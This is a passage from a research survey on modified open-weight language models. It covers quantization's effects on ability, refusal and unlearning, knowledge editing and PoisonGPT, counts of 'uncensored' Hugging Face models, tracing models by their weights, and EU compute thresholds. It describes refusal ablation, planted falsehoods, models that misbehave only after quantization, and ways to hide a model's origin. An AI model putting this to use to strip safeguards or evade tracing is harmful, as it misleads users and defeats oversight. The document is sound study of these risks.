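The prompt worked best on every model except Llama 3. Prompting also works on closed models. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models. They added malicious instructions to the models' input and obtained unsafe recommendations in 94.4% of trials.

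A prompt has to be supplied every time the model runs, however, while an edit is saved in the model's file. Editing therefore makes more sense for someone who wants to publish a model that other people will run with their own prompts. Fine-tuning also changes the file, and the evidence on whether it works better than editing is mixed. ROME beat fine-tuning in the studies by Meng's and Han's teams, while Yang's team found little difference on single facts and a clear advantage for fine-tuning after many edits. In Chen's experiment, the better method depended on the model. These studies fine-tuned their models differently, which probably explains some of the disagreement. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes another way to plant falsehoods, data poisoning, in which someone puts false material in the text that a developer will use for training.

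ROME's main practical advantage is that it needs only one statement and leaves most of the model untouched. Its low compute use matters less, since fine-tuning on a small dataset also takes little compute.

PoisonGPT, which its makers published as a warning, is still the best-documented public release of a model with a planted falsehood. Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* also cites it as the demonstration of the threat. Chen and colleagues think people may already have misused editing on open-weight models, but they give no example. A single false answer in an obscure model could easily go unnoticed, so the shortage of documented cases is weak evidence of how often this happens.

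## Does quantization change how a model behaves?

People usually quantize a model just to make its file smaller, whereas they merge, ablate or edit one to change how it behaves. An 8-bit copy normally behaves much like the original and a 4-bit copy often does, but rounding can make a model refuse more or less often and can bring back knowledge that a developer had tried to remove.

### Rounding four weights

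Four bits can represent 16 different values. To quantize a group of weights to 4 bits, a program spaces 16 levels evenly between the smallest and largest weight, then moves each weight to the nearest level. For b bits, the calculation is:

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2^b − 1)

level = (weight − smallest weight) ÷ step, rounded to a whole number

Suppose the weights are −0.70, −0.22, 0.13 and 0.80. They span 1.50, so with 15 steps between the 16 levels, each step is 0.10.

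| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | −0.70 | −0.22 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Steps above the smallest weight | 0 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 15 |
| Level stored in the file | 0 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Weight the model then uses | −0.70 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Error | 0 | +0.02 | −0.03 | 0 |

The error is at most half a step, which is 0.05 here. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, so the step shrinks to about 0.006 and the maximum error to about 0.003.

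One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If weight 4 were 5.30, the step would be 0.40 and weight 2 would become −0.30. Programs therefore divide the weights into small groups, often of 64 or 128, and give each group its own step. The file must also store each group's step and starting value. With groups of 64, storing each as a 16-bit number adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model uses 4.5 bits per weight.

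This method, round-to-nearest, needs only the weights. Other methods first run sample text, known as calibration data, through the model. GPTQ uses this data to adjust the weights so that they compensate for one another's rounding errors. AWQ uses it to find the weights that matter most and rescales them so that they lose less precision. Neither method retrains the model.

### How much ability does a smaller copy lose?

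Large models lose very little at 4 bits. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 models quantized with GPTQ. On seven standard tests, the 4-bit versions kept 98.7% of the original score at 8 billion parameters, 99.5% at 70 billion and almost 100% at 405 billion. On a harder set of tests they kept 96.1%, 97.4% and 98.9%. The 8-bit versions kept at least 97.3% on both sets.

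Small models lose much more. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much of its ability each Qwen3 model kept after GPTQ quantization. They first subtracted the score expected from random guessing, so a model reduced to guessing counts as having kept none of its ability.

| Qwen3 model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
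| 0.6 billion parameters | 100.7% | 70.8% | 30.6% | 6.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 100.8% | 80.7% | 44.2% | 3.6% |
| 4 billion | 100.1% | 95.4% | 72.4% | 2.5% |
| 8 billion | 100.2% | 95.9% | 81.2% | 2.2% |
| 14 billion | 100.1% | 98.1% | 87.9% | 8.4% |

Zhou's team found that rounding errors grow less from layer to layer in larger models. The choice of quantization method matters most below 4 bits. For Llama 3 8B, four methods kept between 90.3% and 98.1% of its ability at 4 bits. At 3 bits, round-to-nearest kept only 39.3%, compared with 67.5% for GPTQ, 73.4% for AWQ and 88.5% for SpQR, which stores a small share of the weights more precisely.

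The effect of quantization also depends on how much training a model has had. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, a study of more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, found that small models trained on a lot of data degraded the most. It predicts that future models will be harder to quantize to few bits, which assumes that developers will keep training models in much the same way.

Quantizing a model to 8 bits can harm its performance more than quantizing it to 4 bits. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B answered 95.3% of questions correctly before quantization, 92.1% at 4 bits and 65.1% at 8 bits. Kurtić and colleagues had also seen this model's performance drop noticeably at 8 bits. Their 8-bit format rounds the activations as well as the weights, and they had to add a correction for unusually large activations.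 The clinical result may have a similar cause.

Results for reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 seem to conflict but could both be true. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, found that 4-bit weights lowered scores by about one percentage point or less in most cases, and that models with such small losses did not write longer answers. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that quantized models overthink. In up to 52% of their failures, they had reached the correct answer partway through and then abandoned it. This second finding concerns only the problems a model gets wrong, and Liu's team did see longer answers after coarser rounding.

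### Does a quantized model still refuse?

Ordinary quantization usually weakens safety far less than refusal ablation does. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated answers to 1,067 risky questions and judged 7.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8% for a 4-bit copy, 13.5% for a 2-bit copy and 37.0% for an ablated version.

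That 4-bit copy was made with QUIK, which was the best method for Llama but the worst of three for Mistral 7B. The table shows the share of answers that an automated judge considered safe.

| 4-bit method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger losses from tests of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often, although the quality of their ordinary answers held steady or improved. The largest drop was in a model with 1 billion parameters. Refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in copies that used roughly 4 to 8 bits in the formats of llama.cpp, a program for running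 models on personal computers.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found large safety losses even at 8 bits. The Llama 2 7B chat model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before quantization, 42.3% after a 4-bit version of a method called QLoRA, and 41.7% after an 8-bit version. But QLoRA also fine-tunes the model, in this case on ten ordinary conversations. Since doubling the number of bits hardly reduced compliance, the fine-tuning probably caused most of the increase. Bhardwaj and colleagues saw a similar loss in the same model after ordinary fine-tuning without quantization. When Chen's team fine-tuned on ten harmful examples instead, the 4-bit model complied with 85.3% of requests.

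The paper's test of AWQ is better evidence about the effect of rounding because AWQ involves no fine-tuning. With settings that made the output more random, the original Llama model complied with 29.8% of harmful requests, the 8-bit copy with 39.1% and the 4-bit copy with 42.4%.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found no significant change at 8 bits in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. At 4 bits, two of the models changed in opposite directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5 3B went on to produce harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. In human ratings, the increase was 19 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33, but Kaya was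 the only rater.

The results for Llama 3.2 3B are especially hard to reconcile. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of this model had refusal rates more than 20 percentage points below the original's. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant change, and Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with slightly fewer jailbreaks. The two studies used different prompts and different quantization software.

Kaya's main experiment suggests that the software could matter a great deal. In the worked example above, the rounding errors were 0, +0.02, −0.03 and 0. Shuffling these errors or reversing their signs disturbs the weights by the same amount, but in a different pattern. Kaya tried both on the two models whose behaviour had changed. Across six versions of each model with shuffled or random errors, behaviour shifted in both directions and the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the signs of the real errors appeared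 to reverse the change in behaviour, though neither model's reversal was statistically significant on its own.

The change in refusal therefore seems to depend on which weights rounding raises and which it lowers. Two programs can round the same model to 4 bits with different errors, so two careful studies of that model can reach opposite conclusions. General tests may also miss the change. When the rounding errors were halved, Llama's predictions on ordinary text were almost the same as the original model's, but its rate of compliance with jailbreaks was 5.8 points lower.

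### Can rounding bring back what a model was made to forget?

Developers sometimes use unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as copyrighted text or private data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that quantization can undo much of it. They applied six unlearning methods to models fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Two of the methods had no safeguard for the model's other knowledge and destroyed it. With the other four, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before quantization, and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

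The table shows some of the Harry Potter results. The score measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict that text badly, while negative preference optimization trains it to treat the text as an answer to avoid.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other answers | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
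| Negative preference optimization, with the same penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with further training on text to keep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Never fine-tuned on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The last row serves as a check, using a model that had never been fine-tuned on the novels. Rounding did not raise its score, so the unlearned models must still have contained the text. In the tests with news articles, GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much knowledge as round-to-nearest did.

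Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. In the worked example, 4-bit quantization turns every weight between 0.05 and 0.15 into 0.10. If unlearning lowers weight 3 from 0.13 to 0.12, it still becomes 0.10 in the 4-bit copy. At 8 bits, the two values become about 0.129 and 0.118, so the change survives. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to protect the model's other abilities. In one of the benchmarks Zhang's team used, the largest gradient steps are a thirtieth the size of those in Llama 3 8B's original training.

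Rounding does not erase every small change. If unlearning moves weights by 0.01 and the rounding step is 0.10, roughly one weight in ten will cross a boundary between levels and move by a full step. A rough version of the unlearning may therefore survive, which could be why the knowledge did not come back completely.

The obvious defence is to make larger changes, which Zhang's team did only in the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. One model then scored 16.6 on the Harry Potter test at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. But the method was sensitive to its settings, and in one case the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

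Later unlearning methods have had mixed success at withstanding quantization. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) repeated the test on models trained to produce different activations for the unwanted material. Rounding to 8 bits had no effect, and rounding to 4 bits restored a little knowledge in one model and none in two others. *TULIP* (2026) describes a method that withstood 8-bit quantization but weakened at 4 bits. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that quantization disturbed the removal of specific texts much more than the removal of hazardous knowledge.

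After unlearning with *RepSelect* (2026), a method tested on hazardous biology, quantization raised the probability of the supposedly forgotten answers by at most 0.1 points. For every method in that study, fine-tuning on related material recovered at least as much knowledge as quantization did, so a model that passes a quantization test may still retain what it was meant to forget.

### Should a quantized copy count as a new model?

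Most people who run a chat model on their own laptop or phone use a quantized copy. Kaya describes 4-bit copies as the usual form on these devices and says third parties often make them with a single command, but gives no download figures. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for a given amount of memory, 4-bit models answered most accurately when questions were altered to test robustness. A user whose device has limited memory is often better off with a large model at 4 bits than a small one at 16 bits.

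A law that treated every quantized copy as a new model would therefore apply to nearly everyone who publishes a version for home computers, and perhaps to many people who only shrink a model for their own use. Most of them want the model to behave exactly as it did before. Quantization takes about as little arithmetic as averaging two models, so it would never meet the European Commission's one-third criterion on its own.

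Exempting quantization altogether has risks too. If a developer relied on unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge, someone could accidentally restore it by quantizing the model to fit on a laptop. Researchers have also built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantization. Testing only the full-precision version would miss this, so testers also need to examine the quantized copies that people will run.

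A rule based on bits per weight would not identify which quantized copies need testing. Kaya compared two 5-bit copies of Qwen2.5 3B. One continued harmful answers 4.1 points more often than the original, while the other showed no significant change.

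## How many modified models are in circulation, and can they be traced?

Hugging Face hosted about 1.9 million models in the summer of 2025. Three studies have counted the language models there that have lost their safety training or never had any, with totals ranging from about 8,600 to 12,200. Many of these are compressed copies of others. Tracing the models is harder than counting them because Hugging Face relies on uploaders to declare which model they started from.

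### The hub as a whole

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the public records of 1.86 million models. Uploaders can declare that a model is a fine-tuned version, quantized copy, adapter or merge of another, and the paper used these declarations to build family trees. One tree starts from a language model by IBM and contains 146 derivative models across five generations. Of the 18 models made directly from IBM's, five are fine-tuned versions and 13 are quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants.

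Most models on Hugging Face attract few users. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used the hub's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. This removed more than a million of the hub's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of the downloads.

They also found that the use of quantization had grown fivefold and that new intermediaries had begun compressing and adapting other developers' models. Among models published in the year to August 2025, two of the ten most downloaded were 4-bit copies of small Llama and Qwen models. Each accounted for about 1% of downloads.

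### Three counts of models without safety training

Uploaders usually call a model "uncensored" when someone has weakened or removed its refusals. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched model names, tags and descriptions for this and similar terms, and found 8,608 repositories by 9 September 2025. These repositories, which are pages that each hold one or more model files, made up about 0.4% of the hub.

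In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues classified 11,598 of the 17,104 candidates they gathered as uncensored. The newest count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates and discard about 30% as false matches, which left 12,182 models and 178 datasets.

| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
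|---|---|---|---|
| Collected up to | 9 September 2025 | 1 July 2025 | early March 2026 |
| Method | search terms | search terms, then graph learning | search terms and known accounts, then sorting by GPT-5 |
| Models counted | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,182 |
| Compressed copies | 47.5% | 75% | 67% |

Lin's team used a graph, a map in which each point is a model or dataset and each line means that someone made one from the other. They trained a program to judge each model partly by its neighbours on the map. For a model v, the program computes:

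h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ × W × hᵤ

Here hᵤ is a list of numbers summarising neighbour u's description, W is a matrix of learned weights, and αᵥᵤ sets how much u counts. The program adds up the results for all the neighbours and turns the total into a probability that v is uncensored. It can therefore label a model with an almost empty description if, for example, the model's developer fine-tuned it on a known set of harmful answers.

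In tests on models it had not seen in training, the program gave the correct label 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a keyword search. But the researchers took the correct labels from models whose descriptions stated clearly what they were, so the program may do worse on models with vaguer descriptions. It also made mistakes on well-documented models, such as labelling a safety-trained Llama model uncensored, apparently because the description warned about unpredictable output.

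The counts differ mainly because they use different definitions. Sokhansanj looked for models that someone had probably modified to weaken their safety training. Lin's team counted any model without proper safeguards, including ordinary pre-trained models that had never been taught to refuse. This greatly affects the download totals. Lin's models were downloaded about 179 million times, an average of 15,461 each, compared with 43.1 million for Sokhansanj's. Ten models account for 85 million of Lin's total, and at least seven of those are unmodified original releases.

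The searches also covered different periods and used different terms. 10a Labs counted only models published since January 2024, which excludes the first wave of uncensored models in 2023. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", but a model built for role-play may still refuse dangerous requests. The false matches in the 10a Labs search suggest that a count based on search terms alone will include some ordinary models, though it will also miss modified models with unusual names.

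All three studies counted repositories, so the number of distinct models is much smaller than their totals. Without the compressed copies, 10a Labs' total falls to about 4,000, made up of 3,471 original uncensored models and 547 merges.

### How people made them, and how well it worked

Most entries in Lin's count are compressed copies, which keep whatever safety the original had. Of the rest, 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning, 744 from merging and 548 from refusal ablation. Merging and ablation together account for about 44% of these.

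Ablation has since become much more common. In late 2025, a developer released a program that performs the procedure with a single command. According to 10a Labs, people used it to make 54% of the new original models in the first months of 2026. New originals rose from an average of about 89 a month before the program's release to about 338 a month afterwards, and the number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

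Lin's team tested 12 models made by each method, along with the models they came from, on 55 harmful requests. The table shows how often each group answered without using any of 227 typical refusal phrases.

| Method | Uncensored models | Models they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 77.6% | 20.6% |
| Refusal ablation | 68.0% | 12.5% |
| Merging | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| Compression | 68.1% | 71.9% |

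Fine-tuning and ablation removed some of the earlier model's refusals. The merged models answered about as often as their parents, many of which were already uncensored, so merging mostly spread an existing change. This test counts any response without a refusal phrase as an answer, even a useless one, but other AI models also rated the uncensored models' answers as much more harmful.

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. A preprint of the study gave 74.1% for the modified models. GPT-5 judged the answers, and it agreed with Sokhansanj about compliance on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

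Sokhansanj favoured the largest and newest models in each family rather than choosing the 20 at random, so the 80.0% may not hold for all 8,608. Some prompts also asked for political content that is restricted in China but legal in many other countries, and complying with those is a weak sign of danger. However, the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain it. Compliance was not clearly related to model size. The most compliant model was a merge, which complied more often than one of its parents that Sokhansanj also tested.

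### Why downloads are not users

Hugging Face's public download counts don't show how many people use a model. Someone who runs a model on a rented server may download it again each time the server starts, while someone with a saved copy can use it for years after one download. Automated downloads inflate the counts further. Longpre and colleagues found that one widely used program kept downloading an old model as part of its own testing. They reduced this problem by counting at most one download per user per day, but a person who downloads a model on 30 different days still counts 30 times.

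A single download can also serve many people. One role-play service in Lin's study had more than 14,000 active users, who could all use the modified models on its servers without downloading anything. The count also omits copies on other websites. Lin's team found that a third of the uncensored models it studied had spread to at least one of five other platforms.

Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories together had about as many downloads as one popular, unmodified Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which had 38.4 million. Five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the repositories' total downloads. The paper's abstract wrongly attributes that share to the top 5% of accounts.

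The studies disagree about how much people use the compressed copies. Sokhansanj reports that they received only 10.1% of downloads and that most users preferred full-precision models. That figure is probably too low. The account with the most repositories received 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs describes it as a repackager that publishes compressed copies. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated unlabelled models as full-precision, so may have missed many copies.

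10a Labs gives the compressed copies a larger role, partly because it examined software as well as downloads. It found that 43% of applications built on uncensored models mention a separate service for running compressed models on personal computers, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's counts do not include downloads from the separate service.

### What people use these models for

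The best evidence of use comes from applications whose developers chose an uncensored model. Lin's team found 229 of these on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. Two security professionals judged most of them benign and classified 14, or 6%, as malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling.

10a Labs later found 1,643 applications on GitHub and classified 25% as malicious. It labelled the other 75% "ambiguous", meaning that they could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. These include ordinary chatbots and document-processing programs, so the label is weak evidence of intent. 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier without checking its results against human judgements. It also counted software that merely recommends an uncensored model, whereas Lin's team looked for software that runs on one. These differences make it impossible to tell whether the malicious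 share grew.

Lin's team also found 52 websites that run uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The team collected 16,106 listings from three criminal forums, 32 of which involved uncensored models. Most of these 32 listings advertised applications, and the rest gave instructions for building them.

The paper's abstract refers to "hundreds of malicious applications", but its table lists 43 websites and 14 GitHub projects, which vary widely. Some offer sexual role-play between fictional adults, which is legal in many countries, while one site reportedly hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse and had begun to remove them.

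We know more about what modified models will do for terrorists than about how often terrorists use them. In 2026 the organisation Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorist activity. Two had been stripped of their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The organisation also lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI assisted. That list covers AI tools in general, so it does not show how many attackers used a modified model.

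There is direct evidence for some legitimate uses too. Safety researchers need models without safeguards for their experiments. Bhardwaj and colleagues had to make an unsafe copy of Llama 2 to compute the safety vector that repaired other models. Lin's count of uncensored models includes 390 with mentions of medical advice or anatomy and 413 with mentions of offensive cybersecurity. People in both fields ask questions that a cautious model may refuse. A company can test its own defences with the same hacking knowledge that a criminal would use to attack it.

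Developers' descriptions are weak evidence of how harmful their tools are. Someone building a tool for fraud has reason to describe it innocently, and someone advertising a "malware generator" may be exaggerating what it can do. A published application may also have no users. The 1,643 projects found by 10a Labs had an average of about seven "stars" each, roughly equivalent to bookmarks. None of the three studies surveyed users, so nobody can work out from them what share of use is harmful.

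### What uploaders declare, and what they leave out

Readers normally trace a model's origins on Hugging Face through the parent that its uploader declared. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from these declarations, so a model appears to have no parent if its uploader left the field blank, and appears under the wrong parent if the declaration was false. Only 67% of the models had a model card, the page where an uploader can describe how a model was made and what it is for. Later generations of models tended to have shorter cards that relied more on templates.

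Laufer's team found that derivative models tended to have more permissive licences than the models they came from, sometimes contrary to those models' terms. Someone who checks only the latest model's licence may therefore miss a restriction that still applies to it.

Information on uncensored models is also incomplete. 10a Labs could not identify the original model for 6.3% of its entries, and 21% of the original uncensored models had no information on how their makers had removed the safety training. Fewer than half of the models in Lin's count came with a configuration file, which normally shows a model's design.

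Lin's team reports that the first 36 uncensored models appeared on 2 March 2022, but the models could be older. Laufer's team explains that the hub began recording creation dates that day and assigned the same date to everything already there.

Tracing the people involved is even harder. Sokhansanj thought that the largest account belonged to one person, while 10a Labs reports that the account's owners describe themselves as a team. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs count. One of them, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the data was collected, but any copies people had already saved would still work.

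### Comparing the weights

A model's weights can reveal its ancestry even if the uploader declared nothing. The simplest test lines up the weights of two models in the same order and computes their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a·b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two lists of weights, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their lengths as vectors. Identical lists have a similarity of 1. Two unrelated lists of random numbers have a similarity near zero, typically about 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that is about 0.0002.

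Real weights are not random numbers, so a tester needs a more realistic estimate of how similar two unrelated models would be. The reordering problem that makes unrelated models hard to merge offers a solution, because units in the same position usually do the same job in two models that share an ancestor, but not in models trained from separate random starts.

The tester measures how similar the corresponding units are, then shuffles the units of one model and measures again. After repeating this 999 times, the tester calculates:

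p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the original order) ÷ 1,000

If the original order beats every shuffle, p is 0.001. Unrelated models would get this result by chance at most once in 1,000 comparisons, provided their training started independently.

That error rate is fine for comparing two models but too high for searching the whole hub. Comparing one model with 1.86 million unrelated ones would produce up to 1,860 false matches. A tester could reduce that number by using many more shuffles, or by first comparing the model only with the original models that most families descend from.

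File size is another practical limit. The most common repository in Sokhansanj's data takes up about 16 gigabytes. At that size, the 3,471 original models found by 10a Labs would fill about 56,000 gigabytes, so downloading them would take far more effort than doing the arithmetic.

The comparison also works only between models with layers of the same size. It cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, because distillation copies no weights. For example, DeepSeek published a version of Qwen fine-tuned on answers from its own R1 model. Comparing weights should show that this model is related to Qwen but would not show that it was trained on R1's answers.

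High similarity between two models does not show which came first. Upload dates help, but someone can re-upload an old model under a new name. Laufer's team cites a finding by Sclocchi and co-workers that models with larger weights tend to be higher up in a family tree, but this could easily be wrong for a particular pair.

### What survives rounding, ablation and merging

How often such a test would miss a real relative depends on what people have done to the model since. The arithmetic from earlier sections gives an idea of what to expect.

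Quantization and refusal ablation barely affect the comparison. In the earlier example with four weights, the original and 4-bit versions have a similarity of 0.9995. Refusal ablation removes one direction out of 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If that direction holds an average share of a matrix's squared length, the similarity to the original is √(1 − 1/4,096), or about 0.9999. If it holds ten times the average, the similarity is still about 0.999.

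Ablation could also leave a mark that a tester can find without the original model. Each edited matrix W′ satisfies rᵀW′ = 0, so its output has no component along the refusal direction r. A tester could search for a direction that is missing from the outputs of all these matrices, which would be unusual in an ordinary model. Rounding or further fine-tuning would blur this mark, and the tester would first need to check how often unedited models show something similar.

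A merged model's exact parents are harder to identify than the model family they come from. Models fine-tuned from the same ancestor usually have weights close to the ancestor's, and so does their merge, so all of them look highly similar when their weights are compared directly. To tell the parents apart, a tester can subtract the ancestor's weights from each model's and compare the differences, which are called task vectors.

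If the parents' task vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the task vector of a plain average of two models has a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71, with each parent's. With 12 models, the similarity falls to 0.29. With two models, it is about 0.22 if DARE is first used to drop 90% of each parent's changes. All three values are far above what chance would produce across millions of weights, but the tester needs the ancestor and a list of possible parents to compare.

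Some merges are easier to trace. TNG built Chimera by copying whole tables of weights from two parent models without averaging them, so each table should match one parent exactly.

Quantizing a merged or fine-tuned model makes its parents harder to identify, because the rounding errors can be larger than the changes from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moved each weight by 0.01 and the rounding step is 0.10, the typical rounding error is about 0.03. The similarity between the task vector before and after rounding would be about 0.33. A similarity this low is still detectable in a large matrix, but closely related parents are harder to tell apart.

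All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide where the model came from. Someone who wanted to hide it could shuffle the units in each layer and adjust the next layer to match. The model's answers would stay the same, but comparing weights position by position would no longer work. The tester would have to match up the units again first, and any search for the best match makes unrelated models look more alike than they are, so the 1-in-1,000 error rate would no longer hold.

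None of these tests helps when a website keeps its model on its own servers. Lin's team had to identify such models from settings pages, online discussions and network traffic, and succeeded for 65 of 188 sites. One of those sites had renamed its models, concealing their origin.

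## Do compute thresholds in law reach these changes?

The law may not impose any duties on someone who alters a model, even if a tester can identify which model they altered. In the European Union, ablating, editing or quantizing a model would take far too little compute to meet the compute criterion for becoming its provider. The broader test underlying that criterion is whether the model has changed significantly, which could in principle cover an ablated copy of one of the largest open-weight models. The European Commission has sent mixed signals about whether it would apply the test that way. US thresholds are higher and mostly apply to whoever trained the model.

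### The European rule

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A recital mentions that people may modify or fine-tune such models into new ones. But *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible for a modified model or how large a change must be to create a new one.

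The European Commission tried to fill this gap in its guidelines of July 2025. Under these, someone who alters another provider's model (a "downstream modifier") counts as the provider of the altered version only if it differs significantly from the original in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Similarly, under EU product law, an overhaul intended to change a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product.

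Because "significant" is hard to measure, the Commission added an indicative criterion that the modification use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The table applies both versions of the criterion to the two Llama models from earlier sections.

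| | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original training compute | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| One third of it | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Fixed number if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Fine-tuning needed to pass one third | 5 trillion tokens | 5.2 trillion tokens |
| Fine-tuning needed to pass the fixed number | about 700 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |

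The fixed numbers are lower because both models were trained with well over the minimum compute for their category. A modifier therefore gains nothing by not knowing how much compute the original model took. This hardly matters for Llama, because Meta has published enough information for anyone to estimate its training compute.

The guidelines do not bind modifiers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It reportedly adopted them formally in November 2025. The criterion is in paragraph 63 of the July text, although some cross-references point to paragraph 60.

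### Why a third, and a third of what?

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model enough to justify placing each of a provider's duties on the modifier. The modifier should document the model's new properties because authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know about them. A long training run also uses a lot of data, so the duties on copyright and training data are relevant. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission expects the modified one to present a significantly different risk that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

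The guidelines cite no experiment that supports setting the threshold at a third rather than, say, a tenth. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggested a lower figure for a related US rule. They estimated that fine-tuning raises a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the initial training compute, so they recommended counting fine-tuning above 15%. Gains on narrow tasks can require much less compute. The paper plots test scores for three families of fine-tuned models, including Google's mathematics model Minerva, all of which used less than 10% of the original compute for fine-tuning. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

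The criterion uses a fraction instead of a fixed amount because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × P × D operations, so a third of that is 2 × P × D. Fine-tuning on t tokens takes about 6 × P × t, so the modifier meets the criterion when t is greater than D ÷ 3, whatever the size of the model. This is the equal treatment the Commission wanted. But the threshold still depends on the amount of original training data. If one developer trained on ten times as much data as another, people can fine-tune that developer's model on ten times as much data before they become providers.

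This reasoning assumes, as the Commission states, that modifications "typically involve training the model on some amount of additional data". Most of the changes in the earlier sections don't. A forward pass over t tokens takes 2 × P × t operations, so someone who uses forward passes alone meets the criterion only if t is greater than D. Someone who ablates a model this way would therefore become a provider only by running it on more text than its developer trained it on.

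A method that does a fixed number of operations on each weight would have to do more than 2 × D operations per weight. The table shows what it would take to reach one third of the original compute for the 8-billion-parameter model, assuming 15 trillion training tokens.

| Change | Ordinary amount | Amount needed to reach one third |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal ablation | 25,600 tokens of prompts | 15 trillion tokens |
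| Knowledge editing with ROME | 1 edit | about 120 million edits |
| Plain rounding | a few operations per weight | 30 trillion operations per weight |

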